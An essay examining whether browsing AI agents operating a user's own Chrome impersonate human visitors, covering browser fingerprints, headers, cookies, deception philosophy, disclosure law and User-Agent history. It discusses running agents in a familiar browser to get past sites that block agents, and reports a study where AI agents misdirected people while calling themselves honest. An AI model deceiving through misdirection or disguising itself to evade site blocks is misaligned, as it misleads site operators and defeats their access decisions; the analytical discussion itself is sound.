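# Whether an AI Agent Using an Ordinary Browser Impersonates a Human User

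## What a website sees when an AI agent uses an ordinary browser

A browsing agent is software in which an AI model reads web pages and clicks, types and scrolls to carry out a user's task. Many of these agents now work inside the browser people already have. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports that Google added one to Chrome in January 2026. In the article, Charmaine D'Silva, a director of product at Google, gives the example of a family trip for which the agent opens several airline and hotel sites to compare prices. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each offer an extension (an add-on program) that lets their models operate the user's own copy of Chrome.

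An AI agent using an ordinary browser sends a website roughly what its user would send. Although nobody has altered the browser, the site's operator will probably take the visitor for a person. Whether that makes the agent an impersonator depends a good deal on what a browser transmits.

A woman at home opens Chrome on her laptop, goes to an airline's website where she is already logged in, and books a flight from Boston to Denver. A week later she needs the same flight again and asks a browsing agent to book it. The agent uses the same Chrome, on the same laptop, over the same home connection. Current agents can manage a task like this. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven of them on a mock flight-booking form with date pickers, drop-down menus and toggles. All seven completed it, though the open-source agent Skyvern sometimes needed ten minutes.

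### What the airline receives

Every request reaches the airline from a network address, which the airline's server needs in order to reply. The woman's internet provider assigns that address to her household, so it is the same whether she or an agent is clicking. To set up an encrypted connection, the browser then sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. This list can help to tell one visitor from another. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that it split six agents into two groups. They attributed the split to the machines the agents ran on, because Chromium, the open-source code on which Chrome is built, changes the order depending on whether the processor has hardware support for one of the methods. That difference does not arise when the person and the agent use the same laptop.

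The browser also attaches request headers, which are short labelled lines of text, to each request. The User-Agent header names the browser and the operating system. Other headers give the preferred languages, the page the visitor came from and the kind of content the browser accepts. Chrome writes these headers itself, and they are the same in both bookings unless Chrome is updated in between. One possible exception is Sec-Fetch-User, which Chrome uses to mark a page load that began with a user's gesture, such as a click on a link. Its presence may depend on how the agent's software opens the page.

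Once the page has loaded, its scripts (small programs that the site sends and the browser runs) can collect more information. WHATWG's *System state and capabilities*, part of the HTML standard that browser makers follow, defines several values that any script may read, including the complete User-Agent text, the platform, the user's languages and whether cookies are on. The stated purpose is to let site authors identify the browser so that they can work around its bugs. But the standard also warns that any value that varies between users helps a site profile them, and that enough such values can single out one person. Scripts can also read the screen size, fonts and time zone. The combination of all these details is the browser fingerprint.

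The browser fingerprint on the laptop should be the same for the woman and her agent, since it describes the machine and the copy of Chrome. Measurements by Wang and colleagues support this, though they don't test it directly. They ran several agents on one MacBook Air, and three produced an identical fingerprint: Claude's Chrome extension, the open-source agent Browser Use, and the agent in OpenAI's browser Atlas. All three reported the MacBook's screen size of 1440 by 900 pixels and its eight processor cores. Skyvern replaced some of the values and reported a New York time zone, while the other agents reported Los Angeles. The 56 students who served as the human comparison used their own computers, so the study never compared a person and an agent using the same browser. That their fingerprints would match is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one for values that describe hardware.

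Cookies probably matter more to the airline than any of this. A cookie is text that a site stores in the browser and that the browser sends back with later requests. One of the airline's cookies keeps the woman signed in, and when the agent opens the site, Chrome sends that cookie too. Instead of an anonymous Chrome user on a Mac, the airline's server then sees a particular customer, with her name, her past trips and perhaps a stored card.

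An agent's visit can differ most from a person's in the actions recorded on the page. Scripts can record the time of every key press and release, pointer movement, click, scroll and change to a form field, as the logging script of Kang and colleagues did. Where the woman types "Denver" letter by letter, an agent may paste the word or have software set the field's value without pressing a key. The pattern of these actions and their timing is the behavioural fingerprint, and in controlled tests it separates agents from people far better than the browser's own details do. Browsers also have an automation flag, navigator.webdriver, which can indicate that software is controlling them. Whether it is on depends on how the agent connects to the browser.

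### How the agent works, and where its browser runs

A browsing agent runs in a loop. The model receives the current state of the page and chooses the next step, other software carries out that step in the browser, and the result becomes the input for the next round. In the flight booking, the agent might click the departure field in the first round, type "Boston" in the next, and continue through dates, seats and payment.

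An agent may read a page from screenshots, from the page's underlying structure, or from the accessibility tree, a simplified outline of buttons, links and labels that browsers also provide to screen readers for blind users. Kang and colleagues point out that the method affects what information the agent has and when. An agent that relies on screenshots has to scroll to find a "Continue" button at the bottom of the page, while one that reads the structure may have the button from the start, along with text that a human visitor would never see.

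The model acts by issuing a short command such as "click here" or "enter this text", which a program passes to the browser through a control interface. For the two extensions, this interface is Chrome's debugger, which developers normally use to inspect and test pages. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that the debugger permission lets Claude click buttons, type text and take screenshots. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists the same permission for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and related work.

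The model, which usually runs in a data centre, receives a picture or description of the page and returns a command. Chrome, not the model, then sends the request to the airline from the laptop, so the agent inherits the woman's address, cookies and device details without anyone copying them. A "local agent" is one that acts through a browser on the user's own device, wherever the model runs. Access to the user's existing sessions is a selling point. OpenAI recommends its extension for sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn that need a signed-in browser, and Anthropic tells developers that Claude shares the browser's login state and stops to ask for help when it meets a login page or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors).

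A hosted agent uses a browser on the provider's servers. OpenAI's version is the cloud browser, whose uses include finding flights, according to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It could not sign in to any site at launch but now can, though MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the remote session as isolated from the tabs, cookies and passwords on the user's computer. An intermediate arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, runs the browser on the user's device but with its own cookies and history. Google's agent Gemini Spark can work either in the user's local Chrome or in a separate remote browser, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

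| | The user's own Chrome | Separate browser in a desktop app | Hosted browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | The user's | The user's | The provider's |
| Device details | The laptop's | Largely the laptop's | Those of the provider's machine |
| Cookies | The user's existing ones | Its own | Its own, kept remotely |

The difference shows in the browser fingerprints, which few people's laptops would match. Wang and colleagues found that the fingerprint of OpenAI's hosted agent at the time showed a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. The fingerprint of Manus, a hosted agent from Meta, had UTC as its time zone and listed no fonts.

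Hosted agents may also name their operator. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison sent OpenAI's hosted agent to a page on his own site and logged the headers (*ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, 2025). The User-Agent header gave Chrome on a Mac, but another header gave the platform as Linux. The Sec-Fetch-User header was on, as if a person had clicked. Willison first thought the agent was being dishonest, then noticed three more headers that made this a signed request, which carries a cryptographic signature proving which operator sent it, in this case OpenAI. OpenAI still signs requests from its cloud browser (*ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*), and Google puts "Google-Agent" in the User-Agent header of agents that run on its own infrastructure.

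The makers' user guides for the two Chrome extensions don't mention any such mark. Anthropic's list of permissions includes one that lets the extension identify itself to Anthropic's servers for troubleshooting, but the airline receives no comparable identification.

Agents do not all look like ordinary Chrome. In tests by Kang and colleagues, the agents from Anthropic (Claude), Google and OpenAI all named headless Chrome in the User-Agent header. Headless Chrome runs without a visible window, usually under the control of a program, so a site could have picked these agents out by reading one line of text. In tests by Wang and colleagues, however, Claude worked through the Chrome extension and shared an ordinary MacBook fingerprint with two other agents. What a site receives depends mostly on which browser the agent drives and on whose machine, and only a little on the brand of the model.

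### An observed case: ChatGPT Atlas

On 21 October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser for the Mac with an "agent mode" in which ChatGPT could control the page. Willison (2025) published the browser's User-Agent string the same day in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. The string named a Macintosh and ended in "Chrome/141.0.0.0 Safari/537.36". It was identical to the one the latest Google Chrome sent from his Mac, and did not contain "Atlas", "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI".

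Page scripts did not help much either. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, reported that Atlas and Perplexity's rival browser, Comet, both gave scripts the brand name "Google Chrome". It also found that Atlas did not offer the list of Google speech voices the way Chrome does, but a site would have to check for this small discrepancy.

Willison's finding is limited as evidence about agents. He gave one User-Agent string for Atlas as a whole, without checking agent mode separately. Atlas was also a different product from Chrome, which raises the question of whether it was entitled to use Chrome's name. Atlas has also been discontinued. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set its end for 9 August 2026 and directed users to the desktop app or a Chrome extension. With the extension, the browser is Chrome, so no test is needed to show that it looks like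 Chrome.

### The question, and who has to answer it

The woman with the laptop installed an extension and typed a request. Neither she nor the agent edited the User-Agent header, invented a time zone or routed traffic through somebody else's connection. The airline received the output of a stock browser, meaning one whose identifying settings are as its maker shipped them. Apart from the automation flag and the record of typing and clicking, that output describes only the browser, the laptop, the connection and the account. The airline will probably still assume that a person made the booking, because a person is normally the one using a signed-in Chrome at a home address.

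An AI agent's use of an ordinary browser can be described as impersonation, where the agent presents itself as another product or as a human being, or as non-disclosure, where it doesn't tell the site that an agent is acting but sends nothing false to hide it. The facts about headers and cookies are the same under both descriptions. The choice between them depends on whether a sender is responsible only for the content of what it sends, or also for the conclusion it can expect the recipient to draw.

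Developers are the first to choose whether an agent identifies itself, since they decide what it sends to websites by default. An agent that identifies itself may get less done. OpenAI warns users of its cloud browser that a task may stop when a site blocks automated access. But if failing to identify an agent amounts to impersonation, a developer who makes that the default has built impersonation into the product for every customer.

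One concern for site operators is the accuracy of their visitor statistics. MediaCat's *OpenAI’s new browser could break web analytics* pointed out that analytics would count an agent's visit through Atlas as a visit by a Chrome user, and that the agent could click on advertisements no human ever saw. The article also says that human and AI visits are impossible to tell apart, which is fair for statistics based on the User-Agent header but overstated for a site that records typing and scrolling. Operators also have to set rules on access, and some want to charge AI companies for it. An airline that regards the agent as an impostor has grounds to block it as it would block a fraudster, but if the agent has merely not disclosed that it is an AI, the airline may first have to ask visitors whether they are human.

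Users have the most personal stake, because the address, account and card are theirs. *The age of agents*, by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, describes a flight-booking agent as acting for the end user rather than for a single company. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task. If the airline decides that someone has deceived it, it can close the woman's account.

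## When staying silent counts as deceiving

An AI agent books a flight for a customer, and nobody tells the airline, which believes the customer booked it herself. Philosophers and courts have long dealt with people who mislead others while saying only true things, or while saying nothing. A judge deciding whether the silence here counts as deception could start with their definitions.

### Lying, deceiving and leaving a mistake alone

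Lying is narrower than deceiving. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) surveys definitions of both. On the traditional definition, a person lies by telling someone something he believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. This requires a statement, made with signs that have a conventional meaning, such as words, Morse code or a nod in answer to a question. An unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring makes no statement, so she isn't lying, and neither is a civilian in a police uniform. Silence isn't a lie either unless it has an agreed meaning, as it did in the 1987 Californian case *People v. Meza*. A prospective juror failed to raise his hand in response to questions, and he was guilty of perjury because his silence counted as a negative answer.

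A person can also lie through a machine. Mahon's example is someone who enters false answers to a cash machine's questions. So a header can contain a lie even though one program sends it to another. Someone who edits the User-Agent header to name a browser he isn't using, in order to fool the people who run the site, is doing something close to this, but the woman with the flight booking edited nothing.

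Deceiving covers more than lying. Traditionally, it means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can do that with the wedding ring or the uniform, or with a true statement that deliberately suggests something false, which philosophers call a palter. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. In another, an academic books a restaurant table as "Dr.", hoping the staff will expect a wealthy physician. The title is accurate and nobody asked about it, so the example is fairly close to an agent that uses a genuine copy of Chrome.

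Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed. If the airline recognises the agent from its typing, nobody has deceived the airline, even if someone tried to. The deceived party must also hold a false belief, rather than no belief at all. Mahon points out that a person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while a person who thinks it is Riga is mistaken. Many websites process requests without any employee considering, or any program checking, who made them. The operator of such a site lacks information about the visitor but has no false belief about them, and so has a weaker complaint.

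The most important distinction for silence is between deceiving by commission, which means causing a result, and deceiving by omission, which means allowing it. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan drew it in their 1977 article "The intent to deceive", which Mahon discusses at length. They listed four results: the other person acquires a false belief, keeps a false belief, loses a true belief, or goes without a true belief. Each can be caused or allowed, which makes eight kinds of deception. A person who lets a colleague read that the company's chief executive resigned for health reasons, while knowing that the company forced him out, allows a false belief to form. Parents who don't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus allow the child to keep a false belief. A deceiver causes someone to keep a false belief only if the person would have given it up had the deceiver not acted.

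Chisholm and Feehan also count deception that nobody intended, which few other accounts do. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs. According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, Ellin counts withholding information as deception, but only if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. The deception is deliberate only if the person withholding the information also wants that to happen.

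The flight booking involves both an act and an omission. The agent acts by visiting the airline's website, and the airline concludes from the visit that a customer is there. But the mistaken part of that conclusion comes from the airline's own assumption that people operate browsers, which the woman and her agent simply don't correct.

Mahon's own definition requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence on which the false belief rests. If Andrew gets Ben to believe there are vampires in England by having him read a book that claims to prove it, Andrew has deceived him only if Andrew wrote the book. By that standard, the maker of a Chrome extension seems innocent of deception, since Google wrote the code that produces the headers. But giving someone a book you know is false so that he will believe it looks like deception whoever wrote it. It would also be strange if Google were deceiving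 websites through its own agent, while Anthropic and OpenAI were not doing so through extensions in the same browser, just because Google wrote the headers. The reason for using the evidence seems to matter more than who created it.

### What a true message can suggest

A message can convey more than its words state. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called this extra meaning an implicature. Suppose a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but he has implicated that it is, or at least may be, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant.

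Grice explained such inferences by a Cooperative Principle, under which people expect each contribution to suit the accepted purpose of the exchange. From this he derived maxims, including to be as informative as the purpose demands, truthful and relevant. The listener assumes that the speaker is cooperating and infers that he must also believe something he has not said, because otherwise his remark would not be cooperative. The listener also reasons that the speaker has done nothing to prevent this inference and is "at least willing to allow me to think" it.

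A developer who knows that sites will take a browsing agent for a person, and doesn't identify it as an agent, is willing to allow them to think so. That is one step in Grice's reasoning, but the listener must also need the further belief to make sense of the message. The remark about the garage would be useless if the garage were closed, whereas "Chrome on a Mac" is just as useful when software does the clicking. Sites use the browser's name to work around its bugs, and the bugs are the same for an agent. The header therefore doesn't implicate that a person is present, even if the airline infers it.

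Custom could change this. Grice noted that anyone who says "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that she isn't X's wife or sister, because listeners expect a speaker to mention such a connection. If nearly all agents identified themselves, an unidentified visit would similarly come to suggest a human visitor. Some hosted agents already identify themselves, but so far sites have less reason to expect this of an extension in the user's own Chrome.

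A developer can't dismiss this argument just because a page request isn't a conversation. Grice thought that similar expectations govern practical dealings. Someone who needs sugar for a cake, for example, doesn't expect a helper to hand over salt. He also distinguished a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim, and may mislead, from one who opts out by making it plain that he won't cooperate, such as by saying "my lips are sealed." An agent that announced only that it was withholding its identity would be opting out, but an agent using ordinary Chrome gives no such warning.

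A developer might choose true signals in order to mislead. Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that deliberate misleading of this kind isn't morally preferable to lying when everything else is equal. A review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses her example of Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship". If "is" refers only to the present and the relationship was over, Clinton didn't lie, though he may well have misled his audience. Webber (2023) summarises Saul's grounds for her view, which are that lying and misleading need not differ in intention or outcome, or even much in means.

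Chisholm and Feehan thought lying was worse than other deception. In a passage quoted in *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery*, they argue that anyone who asserts something gives the listener a right to expect that he believes it. A liar violates that right and so breaks faith with the listener, which other deceivers don't do. The disagreement affects how harshly to judge a developer who deliberately uses accurate headers to make an agent pass for a person, though on either view the developer has deceived the site. But Saul compares lies with deliberate misleading, so her argument gives no reason to condemn somebody who used the browser already on the laptop.

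### When the law requires someone to speak

Azmat (2025) explains in *Doing Things With Half-Truths* that people have no freestanding duty to disclose information under American contract law or tort (the law of civil wrongs). But someone who chooses to share information must add to it if it would otherwise mislead.

The standard illustration is *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), from the highest court of Massachusetts. According to PastPaperHero's *Kannavos v. Annino*, a summary for law students, the sellers advertised a property as producing income from several households without mentioning that they knew this use violated the zoning rules. They had no general duty to volunteer information, but once they had advertised the income, they had to disclose that the use was unlawful. The court let the buyers undo the purchase even though they could have found the violations in public records, and it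 wrote that half-truths "may be as actionable as whole lies". A Massachusetts appeals court repeated the distinction between half-truths and "bare nondisclosure" in 2026, in *Agnitti v. Philip Morris USA*.

Courts often use section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts to decide when someone must speak. The Restatement is a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and it binds a court only if that court adopts it. As the legal treatise *Negligent Nondisclosure* explains, section 551 can require disclosure to keep a partial or ambiguous statement from misleading, or to correct an earlier statement that has become misleading. A relationship of trust, such as that between a trustee and a beneficiary, can also create the duty. So can a transaction in which one party knows that the other is about to proceed under a mistake about a basic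 fact, if the other would reasonably expect to be told because of their relationship, the customs of the trade or other circumstances.

*Fraud by Non-Disclosure* says that where a duty to disclose exists, silence is as serious in law as a false statement. But judges are reluctant to find such a duty. In the Texas case *CLC Roofing, Inc. v. E.G. Helzer & Mark Thompson* (2019), a jury found that a seller's employee had committed fraud by keeping quiet, but the trial judge set that finding aside and the appeal court agreed. According to JD Supra, the Supreme Court of Texas has neither adopted nor rejected section 551. Langevoort (2025) explains that in securities law, too, the US Supreme Court required an existing obligation before a company's silence could count as fraud, though a company that chooses to speak must tell the truth.

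The woman and the airline are an ordinary buyer and seller, so a duty to disclose based on trust is unlikely. The half-truth rule is a more serious possibility, because Chrome sends the airline a good deal of information. But the sellers in *Kannavos* had brought up rental income themselves and then left out the fact that undermined it. Chrome's headers describe the browser and the device, and the account details describe the customer, who really is the one flying. Neither covers who is clicking. The automation flag does, so a false value there would be much harder to excuse than failing to mention the agent.

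The clause on basic facts would apply differently to different sites. An airline selling a seat needs a passenger and a payment, and it gets both even when an agent makes the booking. A company that pays people to answer a survey is buying human answers, so an agent that fills in the form leaves the company mistaken about what it is paying for. These rules determine when one party can sue another, not when an omission is dishonest, but they show how much it matters what the recipient is getting from the exchange.

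### Impersonating a product and impersonating a person

An accusation that an agent "pretends to be a Chrome user" contains two charges, that the software passes itself off as Google's browser and that it passes itself off as a human. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to cite the same User-Agent header as evidence for both.

HUMAN Security reported that OpenAI's browser Atlas gave page scripts the brand name "Google Chrome". If that name was a claim to be Chrome, it was false. But if a person was using Atlas to read the news, with its agent switched off, the site was still right to assume that its visitor was human. In the flight booking, the browser really is Chrome, but the visitor isn't a person. An agent in Atlas could be accused of misrepresenting both the browser and the visitor.

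The hosted ChatGPT agent that Willison tested gave conflicting information about its operating system, so it may have misdescribed its machine. But its signature identified it as coming from OpenAI, so it wasn't posing as a human user.

An agent cleared of misrepresenting its browser could therefore still be impersonating a human, and vice versa. The first charge depends on what a browser's name means to those who receive it, since a phrase can be literally false without deceiving anyone. Mahon explains that a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" doesn't lie if both understand it as a polite way of saying that the visit is inconvenient. The second charge depends on whether anything in the agent's visit amounts to a claim of being human.

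### Four positions on the stock browser

One position is that a sender who transmits nothing false deceives nobody. The great advantage of this rule is that a judge can apply it by checking whether headers and device details are true, without guessing what an airline inferred from them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses a similar rule in its evaluation of deception between AI agents. It counts false assertions and false claims about an agent's abilities as deception, but not omissions or the selective use of true facts.

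That is a sensible way to get consistent scores, but as a definition of deception it misses the police uniform and Mary's answer about Valentino. AI agents already exploit this omission. *Trilemma* (2026) describes 135 agents that pursued a particular task in a staffing scenario. Of these, 41 made false claims, and another 66 misdirected without making a specific false claim. The agents that misdirected often called their behaviour honest because they had invented nothing. An agent in a stock browser can truthfully claim not to have lied, but someone may still have used it to deceive.

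Others hold that the airline is entitled to infer that a person is using the browser, because a signed-in Chrome at a home address normally has a human user, and the agent's developer knows this. It's no defence that the airline drew the conclusion itself. Saul rejects the idea that people who are misled share the blame for their error in a way that people who are lied to do not, according to Times Higher Education's review of her book, *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*. The airline could have studied the typing more closely, but that isn't much of a defence either, since the buyers in *Kannavos* won even though they could have checked the public records.

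A reasonable belief that a visitor is human doesn't entitle the airline to expect it, or give the airline a claim against the visitor if the belief is wrong. A shopkeeper may reasonably assume that a man buying flowers on Valentine's Day has a partner, but a single man who buys them for himself hasn't wronged the shopkeeper. Chisholm and Feehan hold that the right to expect something comes from an assertion, and using a stock browser asserts nothing about who is clicking. The inference from Chrome to a human user is also getting weaker, because Google now offers an agent inside Chrome.

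A more lawyerly position is that silence wrongs only someone who is owed disclosure. Without such a limit, people would have to correct every mistake they noticed, and a customer would have to tell the airline that her husband chose the flight. This explains why an agent can leave a site operator mistaken without doing anything wrong. It doesn't excuse a sender who arranges true signals to mislead, since Mary's answer would deceive John whether or not she owed him an account of her week. It also doesn't settle when there is a duty to speak, which can depend on custom and on what seems fair. People have had little time to form customs about browsing agents, so a site operator and a developer can both accept the principle and still disagree about every case.

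The remaining position is that whether the configuration deceives depends entirely on why someone chose it. This fits most definitions of deception, which require an intention to produce a false belief. It also explains how two visits that send the airline the same data can deserve different verdicts. One developer may run an agent in the user's Chrome because the user's accounts are there, while another does so because sites block agents they recognise, and a home IP address with a familiar browser will get past the block.

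Motives, however, are hard to prove and often mixed. A developer may want the user's logins and also be pleased that the agent attracts no attention. It helps to ask whether the developer would have made the same choice if sites treated agents and people alike, since the logins would still be useful but the disguise would not. But motive can't be the whole test. An agent that carelessly sends false information still misinforms the site, and someone can fail in a duty to speak without wishing to mislead.

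### Four questions, and a phone call to try them on

Each position gets something right, and a judge can keep the useful part of each by asking four questions.

1. What does the visit convey, both in what it states and in what it suggests?
2. Is any of that false?
3. Did somebody choose the configuration in order to produce the false belief?
4. Did the agent's side owe the site disclosure?

The judge has to consider the product and the person separately. A visit is impersonation if it conveys something false because somebody wanted the site to believe it. If it conveys nothing false and nobody chose the configuration to mislead, it is non-disclosure, and whether that was wrong depends on whether there was a duty to disclose. If the visit conveys false information that nobody chose in order to mislead, that information is an error the sender should correct.

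The questions should also work in cases without computers. Suppose an architect asks her assistant, Tom, to phone a lighting shop and reserve a lamp. Tom doesn't mention her, and the shop assumes he wants the lamp for himself.

| What happens on the phone | Conveyed | False? | Chosen to mislead? | Disclosure owed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom reserves the lamp and gives his own name | Tom will collect a lamp | No | No | No | Non-disclosure, and harmless |
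| Tom adds that the lamp is for his own flat | Tom is the buyer | Yes | Yes | No need to ask | A lie |
| The shop allows one lamp per buyer. Tom says truthfully that he has never bought one, but not that the architect bought one yesterday | This buyer hasn't had a lamp yet | Yes | Yes | Yes, to complete the half-truth | Deception by a half-truth |
| The shop no longer serves the architect, so she has Tom call because nobody there knows him | An ordinary new customer is calling | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Deception without a false statement |

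The last call is the difficult one. Tom uses the same words as in the harmless call, and they are all true, so anyone who looked only for false statements would have to treat the two calls alike. The calls differ in the architect's reason for choosing Tom and in the shop's refusal to serve her. Silence can mean something different when the person refused already knows about the refusal. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over its shopping agent concerns a refusal of that kind.

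Tom may know nothing about the quarrel and think he is running an ordinary errand, in which case the architect is the deceiver. With a browsing agent, the developer picks the default browser, the user decides to install the extension, and the model chooses what to click, so a judge has to find out which of them made the choice that misled the site. It may well not have been the model, even though the model carried out the visit.

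The harmless call is easy to judge partly because everyone knows that assistants phone shops. No shopkeeper expects callers to say who they are buying for, and one who cares can limit sales or ask. The airline knows that people book flights for their families and that secretaries book them for their employers, so by custom the woman need not say whose trip it is. But airlines and their customers have hardly had time to form a custom about disclosing whether a human is making the booking at all.

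## Checking whether the browser's stated name is true

When the woman's agent opens the airline's website, Chrome sends a User-Agent header that names the browser. Anyone can check that name by logging the header and comparing it with the program that sent it. But the header also contains several names that belong to other products. If each of those counted as a lie, the woman would also be lying whenever she browsed by hand.

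### Chrome's text, piece by piece

Eric Rescorla, an engineer who used to work at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, prints a current example from Chrome 149 on a Mac in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*. The left column of this table, read downwards, gives the whole text.

| Piece | What it names | True of Chrome on a new Mac? |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla/5.0 | Netscape's browser of the 1990s, code-named Mozilla | No |
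| (Macintosh; Intel Mac OS X 10_15_7) | A Mac with an Intel processor and a version of macOS from 2020 | Only "Macintosh" and "Mac OS X" |
| AppleWebKit/537.36 | Apple's browser engine, the part that turns a page's code into what appears on screen | Not since 2013 |
| (KHTML, like Gecko) | The engine that WebKit grew out of, and Firefox's engine | No |
| Chrome/149.0.0.0 | Chrome and its main version number | Yes, though the zeros are placeholders |
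| Safari/537.36 | Apple's browser | No |

The text contains false names because websites have long searched it for a familiar word and served different pages depending on what they found. A new browser whose text lacked the word got the worse page, so its maker added the word. Rescorla calls the result an archaeological record of the history of browsers. For example, according to *The hidden meaning of 537.36 in the Chromium User-Agent string* (2021), the number 537.36 was the WebKit version in Chrome 27, the last release before Google switched to its own engine, Blink, and it will probably stay in the text forever.

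WHATWG's HTML standard requires every browser to give page scripts "Netscape" as its application name and "Gecko" as its product. A browser that gave its real name in those two fields would violate the standard.

Browsers started reporting an old macOS version more recently. When Apple moved from macOS 10 to macOS 11 in 2020, some sites broke because they assumed that the version always began with "10.", as an engineer explained in Mozilla's *Cap the User-Agent string's reported macOS version at 10.15*. Games made with older versions of Unity also broke, according to otsukare.info's *capping macos user agent* (2021). Safari and Firefox capped the version they report at 10.15, and Chromium's *Intent to Ship* proposed the same for Chrome, adding that it would slightly improve privacy. The word "Intel" has a similar explanation, and Safari sends it even from Macs with Apple's own chips, according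 to cpeterson in *Return an "Intel" User-Agent string on ARM64 macOS*. On iPads, Safari calls the device a Macintosh so that sites serve their desktop layout.

Google has since made more of the text uninformative to give sites less material for a browser fingerprint. Chromium's *User-Agent Reduction* lists just four platform values for desktop computers, all fixed, so updating the operating system doesn't change what Chrome sends. The header therefore gives the wrong system version on an up-to-date MacBook, whether the woman or her agent is booking the flight.

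Chrome now also sends "client hints", a newer set of headers such as Sec-CH-UA. The WICG specification *User-Agent Client Hints* describes them as a way to adapt pages to a browser without the "historical baggage" of the older header. By default, Chrome sends a list of brand names with version numbers, whether the device is mobile, and the name of the operating system. A site can ask for further details. The brand list doesn't include Mozilla or Safari, so a false name there is harder to explain as a leftover from the 1990s.

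### What the HTTP standard asks of a browser's name

RFC 9110 defines the rules of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use. Section 10.1.5 covers the User-Agent header, which servers use to trace compatibility problems, work around a browser's limitations, and count browsers and operating systems. By convention, the header lists the most important product first, but Chrome's does not.

The section also encourages developers not to use other products' names to declare compatibility, the practice that produced Chrome's text, because this "circumvents the purpose of the field". This is weaker than a requirement, which the standard marks with capitals, as in the same section's rule that a sender MUST NOT include advertising. When Mark Nottingham proposed the wording in 2010, a reply on the mailing list, *Re: User-Agent Guidelines (proposal)* (2010), predicted that many developers would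 ignore it. The reply reported that several people on the Chromium project badly wanted to clean up the text, but that having "Safari" in it was "massively important" to making Chrome work.

The next sentence of the standard says that if a browser "masquerades" as a different one, recipients can assume the user wants pages tailored to the browser named, even if they work less well in the browser actually in use. This gives some support to a developer who uses Chrome's name so that pages display properly, but much less to one who uses it to get past a block, because the sentence is about which version of a page to serve, not whether to grant access.

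The standard also doesn't link a browser's name to a human user. Section 3.5 lists light bulbs, household scales and billboard screens as possible user agents, and says that being a user agent doesn't imply that a person is directly interacting with it at the time of a request. An airline that assumes a person is present because the browser is a signed-in Chrome therefore can't cite the header's definition as its reason.

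RFC 9110 comes closest to requiring disclosure in its rules for another header, From, which holds the email address of a person responsible for the software. A "robotic user agent" SHOULD send one so that a site can contact somebody if the robot causes trouble. In logs that Willison published in August 2025, the Bing and Yandex search crawlers sent this header, but OpenAI's hosted agent did not. It is debatable whether an agent that fills in one booking form is "robotic" in this sense. The standard's example of trouble is a robot that sends too many requests, and under the same passage, software should not send a user's address unless the user has set it up, because of privacy.

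### Other browsers that use Chrome's name

Vivaldi, a Norwegian browser that uses Chromium's code, used to send Chrome's text with its own name and version added at the end. In December 2019 it stopped adding them for most sites. Vivaldi (2019) said in its release announcement that many sites worked perfectly in the browser but blocked it when it used its "true name", and that some of these sites belonged to competitors. The Register's *Vivaldi opens up an exciting new front in the browser wars* (2019) called the change a "Google Chrome disguise", and The Statesman ran the headline *Vivaldi browser impersonates Chrome to avoid being blocked*.

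Brave, another Chromium-based browser, also sends Chrome's text much of the time. In *Does not work with the latest brave browser*, chaitanyapotti (2021) complained that a program for identifying browsers identified Brave as Chrome. The program's maintainer answered that Brave intended this, and quoted a Brave policy against using the text in a way that would make Brave users stand out. But Brave doesn't hide its identity from sites that check more than the text. *detect brave browser*, by 51Degrees, a company that sells device detection, explains that client hints or a script can tell the two browsers apart. A user in the forum thread *Brave fingerprinting measures* pointed out that a page script can even call a function named isBrave.

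Rescorla says that these browsers "flat-out lie" in the header, but he defends them. Because they have the same engine as Chrome, he argues, a site that treats them differently is usually making a mistake, and the false name corrects it. He is open about which side he takes in disputes between sites and users. His defense depends heavily on the word "usually", because he allows that some sites exclude a browser on purpose. In those cases the false name overrides the site operator's actual decision, however petty.

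### Whether a familiar falsehood deceives anyone

The usual defence of borrowed names is that nobody takes User-Agent text literally. A web developer who knows that all browsers send "Mozilla/5.0" isn't deceived by it, just as a visitor who knows what "Madam is not at home" means isn't deceived by that phrase. I think most engineers would readily accept this defence for the words that every major browser shares, and they would be right. Firefox, Safari and Chrome all send "Mozilla", so the word can't cause a site to mistake one of them for another.

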